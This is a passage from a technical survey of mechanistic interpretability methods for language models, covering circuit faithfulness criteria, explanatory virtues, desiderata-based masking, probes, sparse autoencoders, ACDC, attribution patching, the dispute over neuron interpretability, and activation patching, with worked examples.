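These criteria are harder to apply to larger models. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how models with three to four billion parameters learn from examples in the prompt to label sentences with arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar". In Qwen3-4B, a circuit of 79 of the 1,152 attention heads kept about 60 per cent of the model's preference for the right label. With 110 more heads, the circuit did better than the full model, because many of the heads still left out reduce that preference. Under Wang and colleagues' formula, exceeding the full model's performance counts against the circuit's faithfulness, whereas a normalised score above 1 is easy to mistake for success.

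Minimality was even harder to achieve. Gao and Gao identified about ninety heads that look up the matching label, and removing the most important one lowered the preference by 0.09, out of about 1.3. They did not run Wang and colleagues' conditional test, which might have shown that each head matters once enough others are removed. But it seems wrong to require a short list of indispensable heads from a mechanism like this one, so they tested groups of heads instead.

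A requirement such as "at least 80 per cent faithful" must also specify what replaces the ablated activations, because this choice can materially change the result (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 2026).

### Standards for the whole explanation

A circuit can satisfy all three criteria even if the researcher has misunderstood every head in it, because the formulas depend only on which heads are included. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this kind of agreement between outputs behavioural faithfulness. They distinguish it from explanatory faithfulness, which also requires the explanation's intermediate steps to match the model's activations at each layer.

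They propose four conditions that an explanation must meet to count as mechanistic:

- **Model-level.** It explains the network itself. A chatbot also includes a method of choosing tokens, and perhaps a search engine and other tools, and these fall outside the explanation.
- **Ontic.** It refers to things that really exist in the network. A useful rule of thumb for predicting the model does not qualify if nothing inside corresponds to it.
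- **Causal-mechanistic.** It gives a continuous chain of steps from cause to effect. A correlation between an activation and an output is not enough, and neither is a statement of what a component is for.
- **Falsifiable.** It makes predictions that an experiment could contradict.

The causal condition is very demanding if taken literally. Hanna and colleagues, for example, could not tell whether GPT-2's late MLPs compare numbers or look them up. This leaves a gap in the causal chain, and most published circuits have similar gaps. It seems more sensible to treat the condition as a matter of degree and ask researchers to say where their gaps are.

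Many explanations could meet the four conditions, so researchers also need reasons to prefer one over another. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) collect such reasons from the philosophy of science and call them explanatory virtues. They define accuracy as the probability that an explanation $E$ assigns to the data it was built on, and fruitfulness as the probability it assigns to later data. The greater-than circuit was accurate on sentences about wars but less fruitful on rising lists of years, where it recovered only about two thirds of the behaviour.

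Another virtue is co-explanation, the extent to which $E$ predicts several observations jointly better than it predicts them one at a time:

$$\log \frac{P(x_1, \ldots, x_n \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)}$$

Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate circuit research poorly here, because most papers explain a single task and don't count the reuse of another circuit's parts in an explanation's favor. Simplicity is another desideratum, but it has at least three measures that can conflict: the number of things the explanation mentions, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. The first would count a whole MLP and a single neuron as one thing each.

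Perhaps the most useful virtue in practice is being hard to vary, an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. An explanation has it if no small edit would increase

$$\log P(\text{data} \mid E) - k(E)$$

where $k(E)$ is the explanation's complexity. Take the claim that GPT-2 promotes later years, and add the exception "unless the prompt says 'smaller than'". Suppose the exception takes 30 bits to state. If it improves the fit by 200 bits, it belongs in the explanation, and the original claim was too easy to improve. If it improves the fit by 5 bits, it is an excuse for a few awkward data points. Explanations based on sparse autoencoders are at risk on this count, since researchers can always enlarge the set of features, and some features have little effect on what the model does.

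These definitions are less exact than they look. To calculate the probability of some data given the statement "these heads carry the year", someone must first turn the statement into numerical predictions, and two people might do that differently. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's own comparison of methods uses a three-level rating. They are most hopeful about compact proofs, which turn an explanation into a program that proves a lower bound on the model's accuracy. A better explanation should give a tighter bound with less computation. But in 2025 they said nobody knew how to get informative bounds for much larger models.

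Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, narrow the list down to two quantities, faithfulness and complexity. They start from the idea that someone could communicate a model's behaviour by sending an explanation $E$ followed by whatever corrections it needs:

$$L(\text{model}) = L(E) + L(\text{model} \mid E)$$

Here $L$ is a length in bits. The first term on the right is the explanation's complexity, and the second is the information it loses. Minimising the sum would let a very short explanation make up for being wrong. Gauderis and colleagues instead look for the least complex explanation whose error stays below a threshold $\epsilon$ that the user chooses. In simplified form,

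$$\text{minimise } L(E) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(f, \hat{f}_E) \le \epsilon \ \text{ for every component } f$$

where $\hat{f}_E$ is the component as someone could reconstruct it from the explanation, and $d$ measures how far it is from the real one. They apply the threshold to each component because an explanation could otherwise get the overall behaviour right while describing every part as "a mathematical function".

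For the last MLP in the greater-than circuit, the explanation "it promotes later years" is short and would pass with a loose threshold. A stricter threshold would require "it promotes roughly the next 50 years". With $\epsilon$ close to zero, only something like a complete table of the MLP's effects would pass, with a row for every start year and a column for every possible ending. None of these is the correct explanation for all purposes, but once a researcher has fixed $\epsilon$ and $d$, other people can check whether an explanation meets the threshold.

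Complexity is difficult to measure. Gauderis and colleagues divide it into the complexity of describing the parts and their connections, and the complexity of relating those parts to human concepts. Splitting a component into smaller ones improves the explanation only if it reduces the first kind at least as much as it increases the second. An algorithm could reduce the first kind, which depends only on the model. Gauderis and colleagues offer no direct way to measure the second, which depends on the reader, but they suggest favouring structures that people probably find easier, such as sparse ones. This works to the extent that people do find them easier.

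### Causal requirements for a component

In *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023) used requirements to search for model components, whereas the requirements discussed so far applied to finished explanations. They wanted to find the components of LLaMA-13B, an early open model from Meta, that retrieve a variable's value during arithmetic. For a prompt like "x = 62, y = 15, x + y =", they expected some components to copy the value of x to the final token, where later components would use it in the sum.

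Each of their desiderata is a set of triples $(o, a, t)$, consisting of an original input, an alternate input and a target output. If we run the model on $o$ but give the right components the activations they have on $a$, the model should output $t$. Davies and colleagues used two desiderata:

- **Value dependence.** The alternate has a different value of x, say 22, and the target is the alternate's answer. In the example, patching should change 77 to 37.
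- **Operation invariance.** The alternate has a different operation, such as x − y, and the target is the original answer. A component that only copies x should do the same thing in both cases, so patching should leave 77 as it is.

For a set of components $S$, the loss for a desideratum with $n$ triples is the average

$$\text{loss}(S) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \ell\big(y_S(o_j, a_j),\, t_j\big)$$

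where $y_S(o_j, a_j)$ is the output when the model runs on $o_j$ with the components in $S$ patched from $a_j$, and $\ell$ measures how far that output is from the target $t_j$. The total loss adds up the losses for all the desiderata.

LLaMA-13B has 1,600 attention heads and 40 MLPs, and there are nearly $4 \times 10^{25}$ ways to choose ten of these 1,640 components. Davies and colleagues could not try them all, so they gave each component an adjustable weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and replaced its activation with the mixture

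$$w_i v + (1 - w_i) v_a$$

where $v$ is its activation in the current run and $v_a$ its activation on the alternate. A weight of 1 leaves the component alone and a weight of 0 patches it completely. Because the weights vary continuously, gradient descent can adjust them all together. A penalty discourages patching many components, and at the end each weight is rounded to 0 or 1. The patches affected only what a component contributes at the final token.

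The search chose ten components. Davies and colleagues also ran it with value dependence as the only requirement, and it again chose ten.

| Components patched | Value dependence (+, −) | Operation invariance (+, −) | Value dependence (×) | Operation invariance (+, ×) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 91% | 11% | 93% |
| Ten found with value dependence alone | 93% | 11% | 82% | 13% |
| Ten found with both requirements | 84% | 82% | 84% | 91% |

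When the search used value dependence alone, it scored higher on that requirement, at 93 per cent, but only 11 per cent on operation invariance. The components it found were all MLPs, mostly late in the network. Davies and colleagues think these write the finished answer. That would explain the scores, because patching in the alternate's finished answer makes the model output it, as value dependence requires. The same patch fails on operation invariance, where the alternate is a subtraction and the model should still output its original sum.

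With both requirements, the search found nine attention heads in layers 11 to 19 and one MLP in layer 27. Only the MLP was also in the other set, which raises some doubt about whether it copies x or does something closer to the answer.

The best evidence that the heads carry the variable's value comes from multiplication problems. The search used only addition and subtraction, yet patching the same ten components gave 84 per cent on value dependence for multiplication. When the alternates swapped addition and multiplication, operation invariance was 91 per cent, close to the model's 93 per cent without patching. Components specific to addition and subtraction would probably have done worse.

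It was still a small, preliminary experiment on one model, with 90 test examples in total, so each percentage has a margin of error of several points or more. The contrast between 11 and 82 per cent is much larger than that, but the difference between 84 and 82 could easily be chance. Davies and colleagues scored only the first digit of each answer, so a patch that got the tens right and the units wrong would count as a success. They also chose the strength of the penalty after seeing how sets of different sizes performed on held-out problems. The ten components are therefore roughly the smallest set that worked well, and the model may use others.

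Other researchers have adapted the method, now known as desiderata-based component masking. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) applies it to directions within an activation, and *Constructive Circuit Amplification* (2025) uses it to find components that promote correct mathematical reasoning when their outputs are doubled. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the method often selects more or fewer components than intended. It also reports that rounding the weights can cause a significant loss of performance, whereas Davies and colleagues found that rounding usually made little difference.

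### Whether requirements prejudge the answer

Davies and colleagues assumed that some components copy a variable's value, then searched for components that behave that way. A search like this may find only what the researcher already had in mind. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that no method avoids this problem entirely. Even sparse autoencoders, which need no list of concepts, are built on the assumption that features are sparse and correspond to directions.

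The usual reply is that everyone can see when a stated requirement fails. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, supports this. The researchers gave Llama-7B short texts about objects in boxes. In one, a document is in Box X, a pot is in Box Y and a cross is in Box Z. The text ends with "Box X contains the", so the right answer is "document". They had already found a circuit of 72 heads, in four groups, that answered as accurately as the whole model. The circuit was perfect by the standard of faithfulness, but they did not yet know what information the heads passed along.

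They wrote three competing requirements, each with its own alternate input and target. If a head carries the object itself, patching it from a text where the answer is "cup" should produce "cup", even though the original text contains no cup. If it carries the label of the box being asked about, patching it from a text whose question is about Box Y should produce "pot". If it carries the object's position in the list, patching it from a text whose question is about the third box should produce "cross", regardless of what that text has in its own third box.

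In the two middle groups, about 70 per cent of the heads met the position requirement, which surprised the researchers. The heads in the last group before the output carry the object. So the model mostly finds the right object by its place in the list and retrieves the object only at the end. If Prakash and colleagues had tested only the label, they would have got a poor score and known that something was wrong.

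The reply works only if the requirements are strict enough that a wrong explanation can fail them. Value dependence was a stated requirement too, and the wrong components met it 93 per cent of the time. Davies and colleagues found the mistake only because they had a second requirement to test against. Stating requirements still lets a critic point out which one is missing and propose a new set of triples to test it, which is much harder when the researcher has only looked at some activations and found them convincing.

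Researchers also can't tell from a failed requirement what to try next. Prakash and colleagues could find position only because they had already considered it. The fourth group of heads, which acts earliest in the circuit, met none of the three requirements to any great extent. Prakash and colleagues named these heads "structure readers" because of where their attention goes, so this label rests on weaker evidence than the other three.

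## Locating a concept: what it means to say where it is

Prakash and colleagues could say which heads in Llama-7B carry an object's position in a list because they patched those heads and watched the answers change. Many claims about location rest on other evidence, and they can mean quite different things. Someone who claims that "Italy" is in layer 6 of GPT-2 small may mean any of the following:

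- "Italy" is decodable there. A classifier that sees only that layer's activations can tell whether the text is about Italy.
- Something there is active when the text is about Italy, such as a neuron whose activation is high on those texts.
- Something there matters to a task that involves Italy, such as naming its capital. Changing it changes the answer.

A component can be active when a concept is present without distinguishing between the concept's values, and it can distinguish between them without affecting the model's output. A neuron for European countries is active on texts about Italy, but its activation doesn't distinguish Italy from France. A head that detects that the prompt asks for a capital matters to the task, but its activation may be the same for every country. Hanna, Liu and Variengien could identify the start years from a plot of GPT-2's activations, but removing the two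 plotted dimensions hardly affected the model's answers.

Researchers mostly use probes to show that a concept is decodable, sparse autoencoders to find which features are active, and patching or an approximation of it to find what affects the model's output.

### Probes

To train a probe for "Italy", a researcher sets $y_i = 1$ if prompt $i$ is about Italy and $y_i = 0$ otherwise, records the activation $h_i$, and chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise

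$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big] + \lambda\|w\|_2^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of "Italy" that the probe computes from $h_i$, $w$ and $b$. An Italian prompt adds 0.1 to the sum if $p_i$ is 0.9 and 4.6 if it is 0.01, so confident mistakes add the most. The last term keeps the weights small.

When a researcher fills countries into a template, the labels $y_i$ are already known. For a concept like deception, somebody has to decide which texts count, and the probe will reproduce any mistakes in those decisions.

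A high score on the training data can also be weak evidence that a probe has found a concept. GPT-2 small uses 768 numbers for each token position, and a linear classifier with that many inputs can separate almost any 769 points, whatever their labels. A probe trained without the penalty on 500 prompts labelled by coin flips could therefore reach 100 per cent accuracy on those prompts, but its accuracy on new prompts would be about 50 per cent.

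But testing on new prompts from the same collection doesn't expose a spurious correlation. Suppose most of the Italian prompts are about food. The probe may learn a direction for food and still do well on the held-out prompts, since most of the Italian ones are about food too. With more dimensions, a probe can fit more of these spurious correlations. To check whether the probe is detecting food, the researcher needs prompts about Italian politics and French cooking.

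Researchers use control tasks to measure how much a probe could have memorised. Suppose a probe reads the activation at a country's name and predicts with 97 per cent accuracy whether the country is in Europe. The researcher then gives each country a random label, keeps it fixed across prompts, and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels from the same activations. If this probe gets 95 per cent, the original score is weak evidence for a representation of Europe, because the original probe may have learned a list of countries. If it gets 60 per cent, a memorised list is a much less likely explanation. Testing the original probe on countries left out of its training data also helps, because a memorised list wouldn't include them.

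A more basic problem is that whether a concept is decodable depends on the kind of probe. GPT-2 computes the vectors after layer 8 only from those after layer 2, so across all positions together the later vectors can't contain any information about the prompt that the earlier ones lacked. If a linear probe reads "Italy" better at layer 8 than at layer 2, the information has changed form or moved to the position where the probe reads it. A sufficiently powerful probe could decode almost anything from the first layer by performing the later layers' computation itself. Most researchers therefore prefer linear probes, although these can miss a concept that the network represents in a nonlinear way.

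### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need labels. It computes

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where $f$ sets negative numbers to zero and the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the features' directions. The training penalty $\lambda\|z\|_1$ keeps most of the strengths in $z$ at zero. The list $z$ is often 32 or more times as long as $h$. Some versions keep only the $k$ largest entries of $z$, which makes the penalty unnecessary.

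Researchers label the features mainly from the texts that activate them most strongly. In their paper on *circuit-tracer*, a software library for finding circuits of such features, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) add that researchers also sample texts that activate a feature more weakly and often list the tokens it makes more or less likely. One feature, for example, seems to be active at the ends of plural subjects. It is still unclear how best to evaluate these labels.

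A researcher who already has a concept in mind can use labelled texts to look for the feature that best matches it. Suppose a feature is active on 90 of 100 texts about Italy and on 30 of 900 others. A quarter of the texts it is active on are then about something else. The 20 texts that activate it most strongly might still all be about Italy, and anyone who looked only at those would call it the Italy feature.

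The training objective can also make a feature inactive on some texts that contain its concept, a failure known as feature absorption. Let $u$ be the direction for "Italy" and $v$ the direction for whatever is specific to Rome, both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. A text about Milan then has the activation $u$, and a text about Rome has $u+v$, because Rome is in Italy. Ideally, the dictionary has one feature for $u$ and one for $v$. Both have strength 1 on the Rome text, so the penalty is $2\lambda$. If the Rome feature instead has the direction $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$, it can reconstruct the Rome text's activation alone with strength $\sqrt{2}$, and the penalty is about $1.41\lambda$. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, so training favours the one with the lower penalty. The encoder only has to compute the Italy feature's strength as $(u-v)\cdot h$, which is 1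 for Milan and 0 for Rome.

The resulting feature activates on Milan, Naples and Turin but not on Rome. The label "Italy" looks right on every text where the feature is active, so the researcher has no reason to check the texts where it is inactive. A probe trained on the same activations could still find $u$ for all four cities.

$\hat{h}$ may also leave out things the model needs. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates that replacing the activations at one layer with reconstructions from the best autoencoders of the time usually made predictions about as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. If a concept is in the part the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, no feature will show it. *circuit-tracer* adds this part to its circuits as separate "error nodes", which at least makes the gap visible.

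### Pruning with ACDC

Conmy and colleagues' algorithm ACDC looks for the connections that matter to a task. Cutting a connection from component $w$ to component $v$ means that $v$ receives the activation that $w$ had on a different input, such as the Italian prompt in place of the French one. Conmy and colleagues measure the damage by the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of the full network $G$ and the pruned network $H$,

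$$D(G\,\|\,H) = \sum_t G(t)\log\frac{G(t)}{H(t)}$$

averaged over the prompts. It is zero if the two give every token $t$ the same probability. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Start with $H$ equal to the full network, and order its components from the output back to the input.
2. Take the next component $v$ and one of the connections into it, and cut that connection temporarily.
3. Run the pruned model. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold $\tau$, leave the connection out for good. Otherwise restore it.
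4. Do the same for the other connections into $v$, then go on to the next component.

With $\tau = 0.01$ and a current divergence of 0.030, ACDC drops a connection whose removal brings the divergence to 0.034 and keeps one whose removal brings it to 0.090. The threshold limits the increase from each removal but not the total increase. A hundred removals that each add 0.009 would raise the divergence by 0.9.

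Redundancy is a problem too. In the earlier example of a model with two identical circuits, ACDC deletes most or all of the circuit it tests first and keeps the other, so the testing order determines which circuit it finds. Conmy and colleagues found one case in their experiments where the order changed the result.

The metric matters as well. When Conmy and colleagues used the logit difference on the task with Mary and John, ACDC missed the heads that make the right answer less likely. With the KL divergence it found them, but only at very small thresholds. The choice of replacement activations can matter even more. On two tiny transformers built to run known programs, ACDC did poorly with activations from other inputs but recovered both circuits perfectly with zeros. Where ACDC locates a circuit therefore depends on the metric, the threshold and the replacement activations.

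### Attribution patching

ACDC is slow because patching $k$ components on $n$ inputs takes on the order of $nk$ runs (*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, 2025). Attribution patching estimates all the patching effects for a pair of prompts from two ordinary runs and one backward pass (the gradient calculation used in training).

Write $M(a)$ for the output metric as a function of one component's activation $a$, with everything else held fixed, and $a'$ for the same component's activation on the other input. The true effect of the patch and its estimate are

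$$\Delta = M(a') - M(a), \qquad \hat{\Delta} = (a'-a)\cdot\nabla_a M(a)$$

The estimate is the activation difference times the gradient. It would be exact if $M$ were a straight line between $a$ and $a'$.

Suppose the number $a$ measures how strongly a head writes "Italy" into the residual stream, and that it is 0 on the French prompt and 3 on the Italian one. If the logit of "Rome" varies as $M(a) = 4a - a^2$, the gradient at 0 is 4, so the estimated effect is $3 \times 4 = 12$. The true effect is $12 - 9 = 3$. If $a$ were 5 on the Italian prompt, the estimate would be 20 and the true effect −5, so the estimate would have the wrong sign.

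The estimate can also miss a component completely. Suppose a later neuron responds only when $a$ exceeds 1, so that $M(a) = \max(0, a-1)$. The gradient at 0 is zero, so the estimate is zero, but the true effect of changing $a$ from 0 to 3 is 2. A researcher who ranked heads by $\hat{\Delta}$ would put this one at the bottom.

Overestimates like the one in the first example occur in practice. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) compared estimated and true effects in a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The correlation was weak ($R^2 = 0.27$), and the estimates were about twice the true effects. When the researchers gradually changed the activation of one badly misjudged connection from its original value to the replacement, the metric followed a curve that flattened out, much like $4a - a^2$.

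Despite this, their method of ranking all connections by the size of $\hat{\Delta}$ and keeping the top ones recovered previously published circuits better than ACDC on average. Choosing the top connections only requires the estimates to be in roughly the right order. Syed and colleagues suggest shortening the list with attribution patching and then running ACDC on what remains, a combination that did better than attribution patching alone. They also had to avoid the KL divergence as a metric because it is at its minimum of zero for the unmodified model, so every gradient there is zero.

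Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, correct the estimate with a term for curvature. With $\delta = a'-a$ and $H$ now standing for the matrix of second derivatives of $M$ at $a$, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat{\Delta} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

For $4a - a^2$ the second derivative is −2, so the correction is $\tfrac{1}{2}\times(-2)\times 9 = -9$, which gives the true value of 3. In the threshold example the second derivative at 0 is zero, so the correction changes nothing. Dividing the change into steps and recomputing the gradient at each one helps. With two steps, the gradient is 0 at the start and 1 at $a = 1.5$, so the estimate becomes 1.5, reasonably close to 2. On Llama-3.1-8B, a version with five steps reduced the error by up to 82 per cent.

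Correcting every component would require much of the computation that the approximation avoids. Zhang and Wang therefore compute a score, $|\delta^\top H\delta| / (2|\hat{\Delta}|)$, and correct only the components where it is high. The score is 0.75 for the quadratic example, which suggests that the error may be nearly as large as the estimate. They also treat components with an estimate of exactly zero as unreliable, so they would recheck the head in the threshold example too.

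They found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch. The curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function is almost uncorrelated with the curvature that matters, and correcting with it produced errors above 750 per cent, worse than no correction. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) warns that even perfect estimates for single components don't guarantee a faithful circuit when researchers patch many components together.

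### What counts as a place

Each of these methods examines some unit of the model, and the choice of unit partly determines where the method locates a concept. An attention head outputs a vector, so it can carry several concepts. A direction doesn't have to line up with any neuron. Some concepts, like the start years in GPT-2, seem to need a subspace of two or more dimensions. Researchers can also learn a subspace from the results of interventions, as in distributed alignment search.

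Suppose two neurons carry two features, with "Italy" as the direction $(1, 1)$ and "food" as $(1, -1)$. Both neurons respond to both concepts, so each is polysemantic. But there is no superposition, because two perpendicular features fit in two dimensions, and rotating the axes by 45 degrees would give each feature its own axis. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives this as one of three ways neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. The other two are nonlinear representations and combinations of parts that aren't features themselves.

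A concept may also extend over several layers, and some learned dictionaries allow for this. In a cross-layer transcoder, for example, a single feature computed from the input of one MLP can contribute to the predicted outputs of many later MLPs.

Henry (2026), in *Causally Active, Not Decorative*, studied 17 concepts, including negation and sentiment, and found that about three quarters of the combinations of concept and model involved more than one region of the network. In 304 of 442 combinations, ablation did more damage at the layer where the concept's direction stopped rotating than at the layer where the concept stood out most clearly. For negation in GPT-2-XL, ablation at the clearest layer left 59 per cent of the separation between negated and other texts, while ablation one layer later left 31 per cent. These results are a good reason to be suspicious of the phrase "the layer where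 the concept is", although they come from one independent researcher, did not hold for most of the combinations with Gemma models, and measure separation inside a network rather than behaviour.

### The dispute over neurons

For several years, researchers usually held that they had to learn features before they could ask where a concept is, because neurons were too polysemantic to serve as units. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* gives the reason that each neuron's activation contributes to several features in ways that depend on the context. Results from 2023 seemed to confirm this view. Cammarata recalls that when a rater scored the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale up to 14, the median score was 0, and that an OpenAI project Cammarata had started found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable.

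Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that the field had misread the evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, the image model behind the best-known examples, were easy to interpret. When Cammarata retrained it with ordinary architectural improvements, at the same size and on the same data, 99 to 100 per cent of them became easy to interpret. Under superposition, a smaller network should pack unrelated concepts together. But when Cammarata compared versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, the neurons of smaller networks covered broader concepts, such as all cars instead of one kind of car.

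Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so each neuron has two. Many apparently unrelated jobs turn out to have a common origin. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata says the 90 per cent figure depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what one accepts as a single job. These judgements can change the figure a lot.

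*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from Goodfire, reports more formal measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents then wrote descriptions of neurons. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Using the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations undid 73 per cent of the restorable damage from ablating it. Some neurons were still polysemantic.

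The 95 per cent is less impressive than it sounds because random text is an easy comparison. The description "Italy" would pass for a neuron that responds only to Tuscan cooking, because few random passages are about Italy. Simulation is a harder test because it involves using the description to predict how strongly the neuron responds to each token.

In Anthropic's study, which followed on 23 November, Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that its output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. A neuron that adds one concept on one prompt and an unrelated concept on another would not count towards the 1 per cent. The result depends on the J-lens, a method for reading concepts from a model's intermediate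 layers by averaging gradients over many token positions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions add enough noise to corrupt the average, and offer an improved version.

The published replies mostly question how far the Goodfire results generalise. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token, allowing the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share falls from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the number rises from about 14,000 to 286,000. The Goodfire figure also left out an expert that processes every token. When that expert's neurons are included, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons instead of 7.8. This weakens the claim that a small set of neurons is enough for each token, but it doesn't show that any of those neurons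 serves two functions, and inneratom-ai has yet to test the 90 per cent estimate.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts the measurements used. Interpretability should help people anticipate unexpected behaviour, so the descriptions ought to work on gibberish, attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and patterns that the model can only learn from the prompt. This seems right, and it applies equally to the labels of learned features.

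Some evidence also supports learned features. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders found detectors for curves at orientations that no single neuron had seemed to cover. These detectors are in the early layers, whereas Cammarata attributes the mess in the late layers to architectural problems. In language models, however, Arora and colleagues could control whether verbs agree with their subjects through a circuit of about 100 MLP neurons, without learning any features first.

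Even if nearly every neuron has one job, a concept can still be spread across many neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. The location of the concept "Italy" would then be a long list of neurons, each of them interpretable. This may also limit how well a few neurons can detect a concept. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons chosen without labelled examples generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labels.

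## Causal verification: what an intervention shows

A search for "Italy" neurons or heads produces only candidates. To verify them, a researcher should predict the effect of an intervention before making it, because most interventions have some effect and it is easy to fit an explanation to the result afterwards.

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory patching, where researchers usually patch components one at a time to get ideas, from confirmatory patching, where they patch many components together to test an idea they already have. Both use the same operation, so readers can't always tell which one a paper describes.

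### Scoring a patch

Take the French prompt as the clean one and the Italian prompt as the corrupted one, and let $LD$ be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". We copy the activation of one component $c$ from the clean run into the corrupted run. Mechanistic Validity's *A01 — Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)*, part of the documentation for a set of testing scripts, gives the usual normalised score:

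$$AP(c) = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

It is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it fully restores the clean behaviour.

Suppose the French prompt gives "Paris" a logit of 15 and "Rome" 11, so $LD_{\text{clean}} = 4$. The Italian prompt gives them 11 and 13, so $LD_{\text{corrupted}} = -2$. When we patch a head from the French run into the Italian one, the logits become 13 and 12, and the score is $(1+2)/(4+2) = 0.5$.

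If we patch the same head in the other direction, from the Italian run into the French one, $LD$ might fall from 4 to 2.8. The head would then account for $(4-2.8)/6 = 0.2$ of the difference. This is less than half of what we found before, but both numbers are correct.

### Restoring a part and removing it

Heimersheim and Nanda call the first kind of patch denoising, which tests whether a part is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The second kind, noising, tests whether the part is necessary to maintain it. They explain the difference with two toy networks in which components A and B feed into C, which produces the output. Suppose A and B are on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run.

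| Patch | C = A AND B | C = A OR B |
|---|---|---|
| Restore A in the corrupted run | C stays off, because B is off | C turns on |
| Remove A from the clean run | C turns off | C stays on, because B is on |

Removing either A or B from the AND network eliminates the output, which shows that both matter, but restoring only one has no effect. In the OR network, restoring either one recovers the output, but removing only one has no effect. A researcher who only removed parts of the OR network one at a time would therefore conclude that neither A nor B matters, even though removing both eliminates the output.

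Real transformers contain both arrangements. A head that depends on an earlier head behaves like an AND gate, and two heads that can do the same job behave like an OR gate.

Restoring a part can also make a circuit look smaller than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", even though the head is also part of the mechanism, because the neuron's clean activation comes from a run in which the head had already copied "Nobel". Removing parts instead lets researchers identify the head, the neuron and both words.

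Backup heads, like those that take over from GPT-2's name movers, are the best-known OR gates. They usually compensate only partly for a removed head, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study that put the compensation at about 70 per cent. At that rate, removing a head that normally adds 2 to the logit difference would lower the difference by only 0.6. The researcher would notice that the head matters but underestimate its contribution by a factor of about three.

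A whole circuit can have a backup too. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a 20-neuron circuit for each of 16 prompts written like simple children's stories. Fourteen of the circuits had a faithfulness of at least 0.95, but removing the circuit cut the predicted word's probability to a fifth or less in only eleven cases. The circuits for "mirror" and "read" were sufficient but not necessary, since each could reproduce the prediction but much of the word's probability remained without it.

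Parts of a circuit can also be necessary together without being necessary separately. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes extra training that concentrates a behaviour in a smaller circuit. On the task with Mary and John, cutting all of such a circuit's connections lowered median accuracy to 0.52, compared with 0.98 when the same number of random connections were cut. But only 15 per cent of the circuit's connections mattered when cut individually. Conversely, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that high patching scores for every part of a circuit don't show that the circuit needs them all.

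### Choices that change the result

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six choices researchers make when they test a circuit by intervention: the level of detail, whether to change components or connections, the replacement value, the token positions, the direction of the patch, and whether to change the circuit or everything outside it. They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same choices.

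Replacing an activation with zero removes all the information in it. Replacing it with an average, or with the activation from another prompt (resampling), removes only what varies between the prompts. In the task with Mary and John, the next word is always a name, so an average over similar prompts preserves the information that a name should come next. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend zeros if the circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and averages if the goal is only to explain how the model chooses between the two names.

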